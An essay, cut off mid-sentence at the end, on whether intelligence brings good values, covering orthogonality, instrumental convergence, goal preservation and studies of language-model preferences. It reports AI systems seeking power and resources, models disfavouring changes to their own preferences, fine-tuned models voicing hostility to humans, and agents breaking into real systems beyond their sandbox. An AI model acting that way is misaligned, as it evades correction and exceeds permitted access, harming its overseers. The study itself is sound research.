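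This reply may show that people can have moral knowledge, but it gives little support to the claim that intelligence alone would provide it. Perhaps our moral reasoning leads toward the truth because we began with good values, such as a dislike of suffering. A machine that began with the goal of making paperclips would lack that advantage, and further reasoning might only make its values more consistent.

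Kantians deny that Caligula could be fully consistent. Immanuel Kant believed that more rational beings understand morality better and are more strongly motivated to follow it. Christine Korsgaard defends a modern version of this view, in which some moral judgements hold from every possible agent's point of view. If she is right, reason itself gives every agent certain goals, and the argument for convergence does not need moral facts that are independent of us.

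Alan Gewirth made one of the best-known attempts to derive morality from consistency alone. In outline:

1. I have some purpose that I want to achieve.
2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to act on it.
3. So I must claim a right to these things, meaning that others ought not to take them from me.
4. My only basis for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
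5. Other agents have the same basis, so to be consistent I must grant them the same right.

A paperclip maximiser could accept the first two steps, since it needs electricity and freedom from interference, but reject the third. A chess player needs her queen but doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to capture it. Similarly, the machine could defend its power supply without believing that anyone ought to leave it alone. An agent can therefore be both consistent and ruthless, unless Kantians can show that every agent has to claim that others ought not to interfere with it.

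### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon reach a similar conclusion to Bentham's Bulldog with a different argument. They claim that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their reason is that an AI with only instrumental skill would be too narrow to escape human control, while one with general intelligence could question its goals.

Müller and Cannon ask how a program that is only good at reaching a given goal could become dangerous. A chess program considers moves on a board. To threaten humanity, it would have to consider the world beyond the board, including its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology. They call this stepping outside a *frame* and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. People can also step outside a frame to question their goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that enjoying the game together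 matters more than winning.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. Those who warn about AI expect it to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or to plan a bank robbery so that it can bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

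Häggström replies that the program could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program should accept that killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what the phrase means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the claim may be false. If it means more suffering than pleasure, the program can agree and still not care. If it means that killing everyone is objectively wrong, the argument again depends on the three premises about moral knowledge.

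Müller and Cannon's own comparison of a foot soldier with a general suggests that an agent can step outside a frame without questioning its terminal goal. The soldier follows orders, while the general keeps reassessing what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. She can do this without asking whether the war is worth winning.

An agent could also question its terminal goal and find no reason to change it. If a paperclip maximiser wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead, Häggström expects it would judge the change by its existing goal and refuse, just as Gandhi would refuse the murder pill. Dung agrees that such an agent could reconsider its goal but would usually have no motive to replace it.

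An agent may still have reason to change its terminal goal. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. It threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. Häggström thinks the maximiser would agree, because that would lead to more paperclips. It would change its terminal goal because doing so served that goal, without discovering that ecosystems are more valuable.

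The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence could not see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason could never have had paperclips as its terminal goal. Its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until I find something worthier". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed terminal goal, which his opponents deny.

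People do seem to change their terminal goals after thinking about them, which is the best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view. Dung suggests that our real terminal goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. But then we would have to treat a parent's love or a religious vocation as a mere means to satisfying those drives. He also suggests, more convincingly, that engineers commonly train an AI by rewarding it for something they have chosen, and that the AI's reasoning doesn't affect the choice. Some programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train an AI with much broader abilities using whatever reward they chose.

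Müller and Cannon consider an AI that understands morality but lacks the motivation to act on it. They reply that it might then lack motivation altogether, and question whether such a machine would be dangerous. But a machine can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to do other things, as the paperclip maximiser is.

### Do people expect intelligent machines to be moral?

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett tested whether people assume that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. They ran nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants, most of them British, and registered their plans in advance. In the main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

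In one study, 695 people read that experts had rated a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Those told only that intelligence was high expected more morality than those told only that it was low. In another study, participants first read about an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI, then learned that a breakthrough had produced superhuman intelligence, through a pill for Tom or an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected morality rose by about 1.1 points for OmegaAI but only 0.2 for Tom.

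People might have meant only that a more intelligent AI would *know* more about morality. To check this, Myers and Everett told 362 new participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and then asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. The table shows how the average ratings changed after the breakthrough.

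| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Change for OmegaAI | Change for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Moral motivation | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Danger | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Tom's small gain in trustworthiness could be due to chance. The effect on perceived danger was inconsistent. In another study, 365 people rated directly how much the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI. They again expected moral motivation to increase, though less than moral competence. This time, they expected OmegaAI to become more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

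The participants were judging short descriptions, mostly about intelligence, not systems they had used. Some may have assumed that OmegaAI's developers would make it behave well. Myers and Everett think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the breakthrough concerned only intelligence and people drew similar conclusions about Tom. They also note an earlier study with the opposite result, in which people saw humans with artificially enhanced intelligence as less moral.

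Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is only about which agents are possible, so someone could accept it and still expect OmegaAI to be moral. Myers and Everett also acknowledge that what the public believes doesn't determine whether the thesis is true. In their results, many people seem to expect good intentions even from a machine described only as good at achieving its goals. That is a reason to be wary of the feeling that a brilliant machine would surely recognize how pointless paperclips are.

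## Would reflection and competition push agents towards the same goals?

Two agents with very different goals can still compete for the same electricity. In the market, the clip-maximiser and the stamp-maximiser both do better if they arrive early, carry a large bag and avoid thieves. Agents that rely on the same means might also come to share the same goals, either because reflection changes what they want or because rivals with other goals die out.

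### Means that suit almost any end

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Under this thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving these makes success more likely for a wide range of terminal goals and situations. He lists survival, unchanged terminal goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Taylor used these convergent instrumental goals to define intelligence.

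Bostrom avoids the word "drives" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. The paperclip maximiser has the same kind of reason to protect itself.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before. But if acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

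Convergence also lets an observer recognise intelligence without knowing its goals. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it before we knew what it did, because such a machine would be useful for many different purposes.

None of this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which is about terminal goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has used up all the metal it can reach except its own hardware. It will turn itself into a last batch of clips, giving up its survival, intelligence and resources. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would refuse, though until then the two might have behaved identically. Bostrom gives a similar warning about cooperation. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which helps people to get more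 digits, will turn on them as soon as it expects to get more without them.

### How many goals lead to power?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2024), tested the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Given any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. But Gallow finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and those that give her more options later, and that she is somewhat more likely than not to want her desires left alone. He thinks these biases offer only weak support for Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

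An option can leave an agent with more choices and still put it in danger. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can stop or play a round of Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. If she can play at most five rounds, she has six possible plans, only one of which involves never playing. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a five in six chance that she plays at least once.

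But this game ends when Sia stops, so staying alive gives her nothing further to do. Outside such games, surviving usually leaves an agent with many more options than dying does. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single prize and another leads to a hall with nine different prizes. An agent with random tastes is as likely to prefer the prize in the room to any particular prize in the hall as the other way around. Yet nine out of ten such agents will choose the hall, because their favourite prize is there. So agents can strongly agree about the first step even if Gallow's result about pairs of complete plans is correct.

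Tarsney looks for a definition of power that works for any ranking of final outcomes. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and generates its utility function at random without favouring any outcome. He concludes that power is to some extent a convergent instrumental goal, but that we can't always say which of two options offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

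For example, suppose shop A is always open and stocks four goods out of ten. Shop B stocks all ten but is open only 60 per cent of the time, and an agent that finds it shut has to take the tenth good, which shop A doesn't stock. If an agent cares only about getting one particular good, B is the better choice for six of the ten possible favourites. If an agent would be equally happy with anything except one particular good, it never does better at B, and it does better at A if the good it dislikes is the tenth. So neither shop gives more power to agents in general.

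But if shop B were always open, no agent could do worse there than at A. Tarsney likewise finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. It is less useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent choosing between two ordinary jobs than that of an agent that could take over the world.

The blogger Arepo, who also wrote the essay on two and a half orthogonality theses, criticises instrumental convergence more broadly in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026). Arepo argues that the concept has always been too vague to yield real predictions and probably can't be repaired, and that even on the most reasonable reading it describes AI behaviour poorly. Arepo also classes it with predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and says such predictions have a very poor record.

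Tarsney's work answers the charge of incoherence well by giving the concept a precise meaning and deriving results from it. It also supports part of Arepo's complaint, because the precise version leaves many choices unpredicted. No theorem can settle whether the concept describes real systems. Arepo criticises its use to explain an incident in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that swarms of agents at OpenAI worked together to acquire resources and internet access, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected. But they also report that agents sacrificed themselves, which a simple prediction of self-preservation would have missed.

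Convergence also depends on how an agent chooses its actions. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that the space of possible plans is not enough to produce it. Power may be useful for most goals, but an agent will seek it for that reason only if something in its decision-making responds to this usefulness. Ana's habit of walking to the station serves a goal, but it doesn't respond to the usefulness of power, so it gives her no reason to buy the railway.

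### Would an agent protect its terminal goal?

The most important convergent goal for this question is keeping one's terminal goal unchanged. If nearly all agents have this goal, reflection should make their terminal goals more stable rather than more alike.

Bostrom's reasoning is the same as Gandhi's in the story, where he refuses the murder pill because he foresees what he would do after taking it. Bostrom thinks that keeping a goal is more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. A clip-maximiser loses little if someone deletes it and a perfect copy carries on, but it loses a great deal if it survives and its goal changes to collecting stamps.

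*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that this reasoning fails. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and doesn't do what is needed to achieve it. While the clip-maximiser wants clips, it hasn't abandoned its goal, and once it has, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to serve. So giving up the goal seems never to make it irrational.

This objection is persuasive if a goal only tells an agent what to do while it has that goal. But a utility function like Ana's ranks whole outcomes, including what happens later. If the clip-maximiser wants as many clips as possible over all time, taking a pill that will make it indifferent to clips is a bad choice by the goal it has when it takes the pill. The objection does show that whether an agent has reason to preserve its goal depends on the kind of goal it has. An agent that cared only about the clips it made today would have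 no reason to protect its goal for tomorrow.

Bostrom also describes four situations in which an agent might change its terminal goal on purpose:

1. *Others can see its goals and draw conclusions from them.* Nobody will lend money to a clip-maximiser that would keep the money whenever this meant more clips. It could get the loan by making the keeping of promises one of its terminal goals and letting the lender check.
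2. *Others have preferences about its goals.* The agent may change to please them or to frustrate them. Häggström's captured paperclip maximiser, which agrees to value ecosystems in return for a mountain of clips, is in this position.
3. *It has a goal about its own goals.* For example, it may want to become an agent that is motivated by compassion.
4. *Part of its goal costs too much to store or use.* Suppose a clause about unusual clips takes up memory worth 50 clips. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the clause will ever matter, and it would then be worth 10,000 clips, its expected value is only 10 clips. The agent should delete it.

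In each case the agent changes its goal because the change serves the old one, so agents with different goals will generally change in different ways. Promise-keeping is a partial exception. If trading partners insist on it, agents that began with no goals in common could all come to value it for its own sake, though their other goals would still differ.

People are more relaxed about changes to their values. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, without feeling that love yet. Bostrom suggests they may already want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or want the experience of being a parent. He also thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are.

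### Means that become ends

The British philosopher Nick Land argues that agents come to want survival, resources and intelligence for their own sake, not only as tools for reaching some other goal. For example, natural selection favoured animals that ate, and animals now enjoy eating. Land thinks nature has never produced a terminal value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Intelligence improves every other means, so he expects the most capable agents to want more intelligence above all. This is a version of the diagonality that Taylor rejects, though Land does not expect agents to converge on kindness.

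The writer lumpenspace develops Land's view in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, that a machine may understand exactly what people want and not care, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible somewhere in the space of minds. It therefore doesn't dispute weak orthogonality. It disputes that goals like the paperclip maximiser's would last in agents that arise through realistic training, improve themselves and compete. Among these agents, lumpenspace argues, goals that lead directly to more intelligence, more options and a better world model have an advantage.

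According to lumpenspace, a paperclip maximiser that hopes to win such a competition must do all of the following:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep the idea of a paperclip coherent as its description of the world changes;
- go on treating paperclips as its terminal goal after finding out that it has this goal by accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motivation more adaptable;
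- defend its future against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

An agent that valued intelligence would have to learn physics and beat its rivals, just as a paperclip maximizer would. The maximizer's extra work is supposed to come from keeping paperclips as its goal. Lumpenspace accepts that it could do this, but thinks it might lose to rivals that don't have to.

Lumpenspace also cites people as evidence that goals become more general as intelligence grows. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for status and exploration, and their descendants have built rockets and the Large Hadron Collider, and have ruined their lives over chess. However, as Lumpenspace admits, people have also kept their taste for sugar and sex. Much of the change is also instrumental. A physicist may study particles partly to impress colleagues, which is a new means to the old goal of status.

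### What does it cost to keep a fixed goal?

How much an agent loses by protecting its goal depends on whether the spending grows with its resources. Suppose two agents start with 100 units of resources and double whatever they invest each year. One invests everything. If the other spends 1 per cent of its resources every year on protecting its goal, it will have about 37 per cent as much as its rival after a century and less than a twenty-thousandth as much after a thousand years. If it spends one unit a year instead, it will always have at least 98 per cent as much as its rival.

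Storing a definition of "paperclip" seems to take a fixed amount of resources. The agent can also put off hard questions, such as whether a microscopic speck of bent wire counts as a clip, until it is ready to make clips, and by then the competition may be over. Guarding against changes of goal could take more resources, because an agent that spreads over many machines has more copies of itself to check.

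An agent that values intelligence would face these problems too. It would need to know what counts as intelligence, and Legg and Hutter, Yudkowsky, Taylor and Choi all measure it differently. If the agent settled on a poor measure, it might fill its memory with answers to useless questions. It would also have to protect its goal from change, and it would find that this goal, too, was an accident of its training. But learning where a goal came from is not a reason to drop it. Parents, for example, don't usually stop loving their children when they read that this love came from evolution.

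Bostrom gives a further reason to doubt that competition favours a love of intelligence. Thinking takes time, energy and memory, and sometimes the benefit is too small to justify using them. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. A paperclip maximiser can devote resources to intelligence only as long as doing so helps it make more paperclips. An agent that loves intelligence for its own sake will be tempted to go further, which could be a handicap in a close contest.

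Lumpenspace replies that showing an agent *can* pursue intelligence as a means does not establish which agents will win, because winning also depends on whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises. That is true, but the argument still lacks evidence that valuing intelligence for its own sake survives these better than valuing it as a well-understood means to other goals.

### Which values win a competition?

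Paul Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser. Both can gather resources in the same way and need to differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes clips. If the assumption is right, agents with very different terminal goals do equally well, so competition doesn't favour some goals over others.

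Carlsmith thinks this may well be wrong. He imagines agents with "locust-like" values, which want only to grow and consume as fast as they can. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one just 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maximiser would not copy this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into clips. If the extra speed decides who gets the next galaxy, the locusts win. An agreement to avoid the waste could suit both a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser, but locusts have no interest in one because they want the waste.

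He lists other possible disadvantages. An agent that refuses to lie may lose to one that is willing to, and rivals can attack an agent through the fragile human beings it has to protect. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value doesn't have to use resources to control them. Some values may also be easier to persuade others to adopt.

Carlsmith agrees with Land that there is a pressure towards valuing useful things for their own sake. But in his examples the pressure favours growth and power, which don't always go with reflection. He suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage, since they don't stop to ask whether their strategy causes suffering that they would object to. Lumpenspace, by contrast, expects reflection to be part of what makes an agent win.

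Simple replicators raise the same difficulty. If a simple program doubles in number every hour and a much cleverer one doubles every day, then after three days a single copy of the simple program could have 2<sup>72</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, descendants, while the clever one would have eight. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay pointed to the success of ants and suggested that a world where copying is easy might favour huge numbers of small, fast-changing agents. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with us to rule the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This is a fair point about control, but a weaker one about selection, which favours whatever leaves more copies, whether or not it controls anything.

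Carlsmith expects locusts to need high intelligence eventually, because they would have to build spaceships and fight clever opponents, but he allows that something simpler, like a virus, could also succeed. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, competition need not settle on one kind of agent.

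### Selection among agents and change within one

Even if agents that love intelligence always won, this would not show that a paperclip maximiser would come to love intelligence. Suppose there are 999 paperclip maximisers and one agent that loves intelligence, whose descendants multiply 10 per cent faster in each generation. Those descendants will be in the majority after 73 generations, although no paperclip maximiser has changed its goal.

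Grace (2021) draws this distinction when she asks how arguments for consistent preferences could affect a real AI. They might give the agent itself a reason to reform its preferences, or they might influence the process that produces agents, such as design or selection for success. Lumpenspace's argument is strongest when applied to that process. For a single agent that understands its own goal, Bostrom's argument for goal preservation suggests a reason to keep that goal. A paperclip maximizer that came to value intelligence instead would normally make fewer paperclips.

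Timing also matters because selection requires many agents, differences between them and enough generations. If one paperclip maximiser defeats all its rivals in the tenth generation, selection stops. Bostrom calls an agent without serious rivals a *singleton*.

Lumpenspace calls this possibility the real crux, but answers that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats, and prevent its descendants from turning against it. Lumpenspace also argues that real neural networks are too untidy to keep a goal perfectly fixed, and finds it contradictory to imagine a machine that is clever enough to conquer the world but never notices that its goal is a product of training.

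But a singleton can do all this work for the sake of paperclips, and it can notice where its goal came from without caring. Its descendants pose a more serious risk. If it sends copies to distant stars, small errors could make some of them more inclined to grow, and selection would start again. Carlsmith is unsure whether any agent could prevent this, since it would take great foresight and control over conflicts both inside and outside the system. A singleton that stayed small, or that could check every copy reliably, would avoid the problem.

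### What would count against the argument?

Lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against the view:

- Increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained on, even when their description of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general interest in keeping their options open.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals in complex environments.
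- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AI.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection has time to act. Lumpenspace says that this would make the view much less comforting, even if it was correct in the long run.

Few essays on this subject offer such a list, but the tests are still imprecise. One sympathetic reader had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on. A change in a model's goals during training would not confirm the claim, because the goals might have changed in any direction, and Land's view requires them to move towards intelligence.

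A useful test of competition would also need two agents that start with equal abilities and both understand how useful intelligence is, where one wants it for its own sake and the other wants it only to make paperclips. An agent that seeks intelligence would probably beat one that ignores it, but Bostrom would predict that result too, so it wouldn't count against his view.

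## What do language models show about capability and values?

Several of lumpenspace's tests concern what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes more capable. Language models are the most general artificial agents available to study today, and researchers have begun to measure and change their preferences.

Language models are a narrow sample of possible minds. Developers train nearly all of them to predict much the same human writing, then train them further by similar methods to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Even if every capable model turned out to be kind, a capable and cruel one might still be possible. The models are better evidence of which combinations of intelligence and goals realistic training tends to produce. However, a single model that clearly combined great skill with a bizarre terminal goal would prove that this combination is possible.

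### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair in both orders, because some models always pick the same letter when they have no preference.

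They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little from one occasion to the next, around an average μ and with a variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of numbers fits the answers well, the model has no consistent ranking.

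The fit improved as models became larger, and preference cycles, like that of the agent who could lose three pence swapping fruit, became rarer. An agent that tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60 per cent of the time.

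Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also rated future changes to their own preferences less favourably. This fits Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

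The models' utilities also became more alike as capability rose. The researchers suspect that this happened because the models' training data overlap. More capable models would learn both the facts and the opinions in that shared text more closely, and so agree more on both. If so, the convergence may not support diagonality, the view that growing intelligence leads all agents to the same goals. Testing whether intelligence itself has this effect would require training equally capable models on very different text.

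One participant in *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether there is a natural concept of good, thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely mirroring human values to understanding what it means to be good. The participant had once taken AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability, but finds the newer models much easier to explain if superhuman ability in every field brings superhuman morality.

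Comparing language models with AlphaZero is not a fair test, because AlphaZero trained only on board games, while language models learn from centuries of moral argument and developers then reward them for behaving well. Heylighen thinks models absorb human values from text, so he would expect the same improvement even if intelligence in general had no link to morality. Understanding what is good is also a matter of belief, so a model could understand it without caring about it.

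### The same choice inside a different task

Survey answers often depend on the wording, so Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with relabeled options, and in the middle of long software records. The rankings hardly changed across these versions.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) object that none of these variations changes the model's task. They asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script, and compared the answers with those to the bare question. The broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two contexts. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

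The rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

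Trhlik and colleagues do not determine whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects. Even a journalist with settled opinions may choose different examples for a newspaper and a video blog. Either way, the exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life describes a model's answers in one setting and could differ in another.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) looked for contradictions between a model's answers. For example, a model that would rather save a forest than build a museum should still prefer to save the forest if it turns out to contain a rare species. The study used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For each alternative, a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse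 one.

The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average. The table shows five models that the researchers tested both with and without a chance to reason before answering.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
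| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time, so they had not simply misunderstood the ladders. But the test is strict, because a single dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of getting each of the six steps right would pass only about 61 per cent of the time. Most of the ladders that failed still showed a clear upward trend, so the models generally preferred better outcomes, but their preferences contained many small contradictions.

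Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not rise steadily with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. This comparison is imperfect because developers often train small models on the output of large ones. In the experiments with different writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. Mazeika and colleagues may therefore have measured a real pattern that does not extend to every kind of consistency.

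### Do the preferences motivate anything?

If someone offered a paperclip maximiser a million paperclips for the best essay, it would write the best essay it could. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models also work harder for outcomes they prefer.

The researchers first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had set aside for testing. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, the researchers promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without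 knowing which prize each was written for.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the panel preferred work from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% |

The result for preferred prizes is within the range expected from chance. The models could do better work, since a direct plea produced it. Perhaps they did not believe that the sponsor existed, but they wrote worse when the prize would fund something harmful, so they were not ignoring the prize altogether. Developers train models not to assist with harm, and that training could make a model hold back without giving it a ranking of outcomes to pursue.

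Preferences may still affect other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from choices between actions with uncertain results, instead of asking models which outcomes they liked. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the stated ones. A model's choices within a task can therefore follow a pattern that its questionnaire answers describe poorly.

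### Changing a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences by *fine-tuning* it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to choose each outcome as often as the members of a simulated citizens' assembly voted for it. Another language model played the members, with backgrounds drawn from the US census. After about 10,000 training questions, Llama agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of new questions, up from 73.2 per cent.

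To protect the model's general ability, the researchers penalised changes to its internal activity on ordinary text. On open questions, the model chose its own highest-ranked outcome 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent. This shows that engineers can change a model's stated preferences without destroying its general ability. However, the old and new preferences were both recognisably human, so the experiment provides little evidence about a goal like making paperclips.

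In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues produced a much stranger change by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none to the same questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

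In the controls, models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. In the original data, the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

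Later work made the effect easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports. The models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers remained coherent. Researchers at OpenAI found that an internal feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", strongly influenced the effect. They largely restored the model's earlier behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

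These results give evidence both for and against the idea that capability and values are separate. A few thousand examples changed how a model treated people, but it could still understand questions and answer them fluently, as one would expect if a model's skill does not depend on its good behaviour. Fluency is only a rough check, though, because a model could get worse at difficult mathematics and still sound sensible.

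On the other hand, the model became hostile without being trained to. The training covered one narrow programming habit, but the model's broader attitudes changed too. If an agent's values were held in a separate utility function, we would not expect teaching it a bad programming habit to change its views on human freedom. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that language models store each skill and each value separately. It does not show that greater intelligence favours kindness, since the hostile version and the original began with the same abilities.

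That also limits how well these experiments can test Taylor's argument from reward shaping, that almost every way of building agents makes some values more conducive to capability than others. To test this on language models, researchers would have to instil different values early in training, give the models the same data and computing power, and see whether one set of values regularly produced more capable models. Fine-tuning a finished model can't answer this question, because the model has already acquired most of its skills.

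### A skilled model with poor judgement

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a piece of secret text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet.

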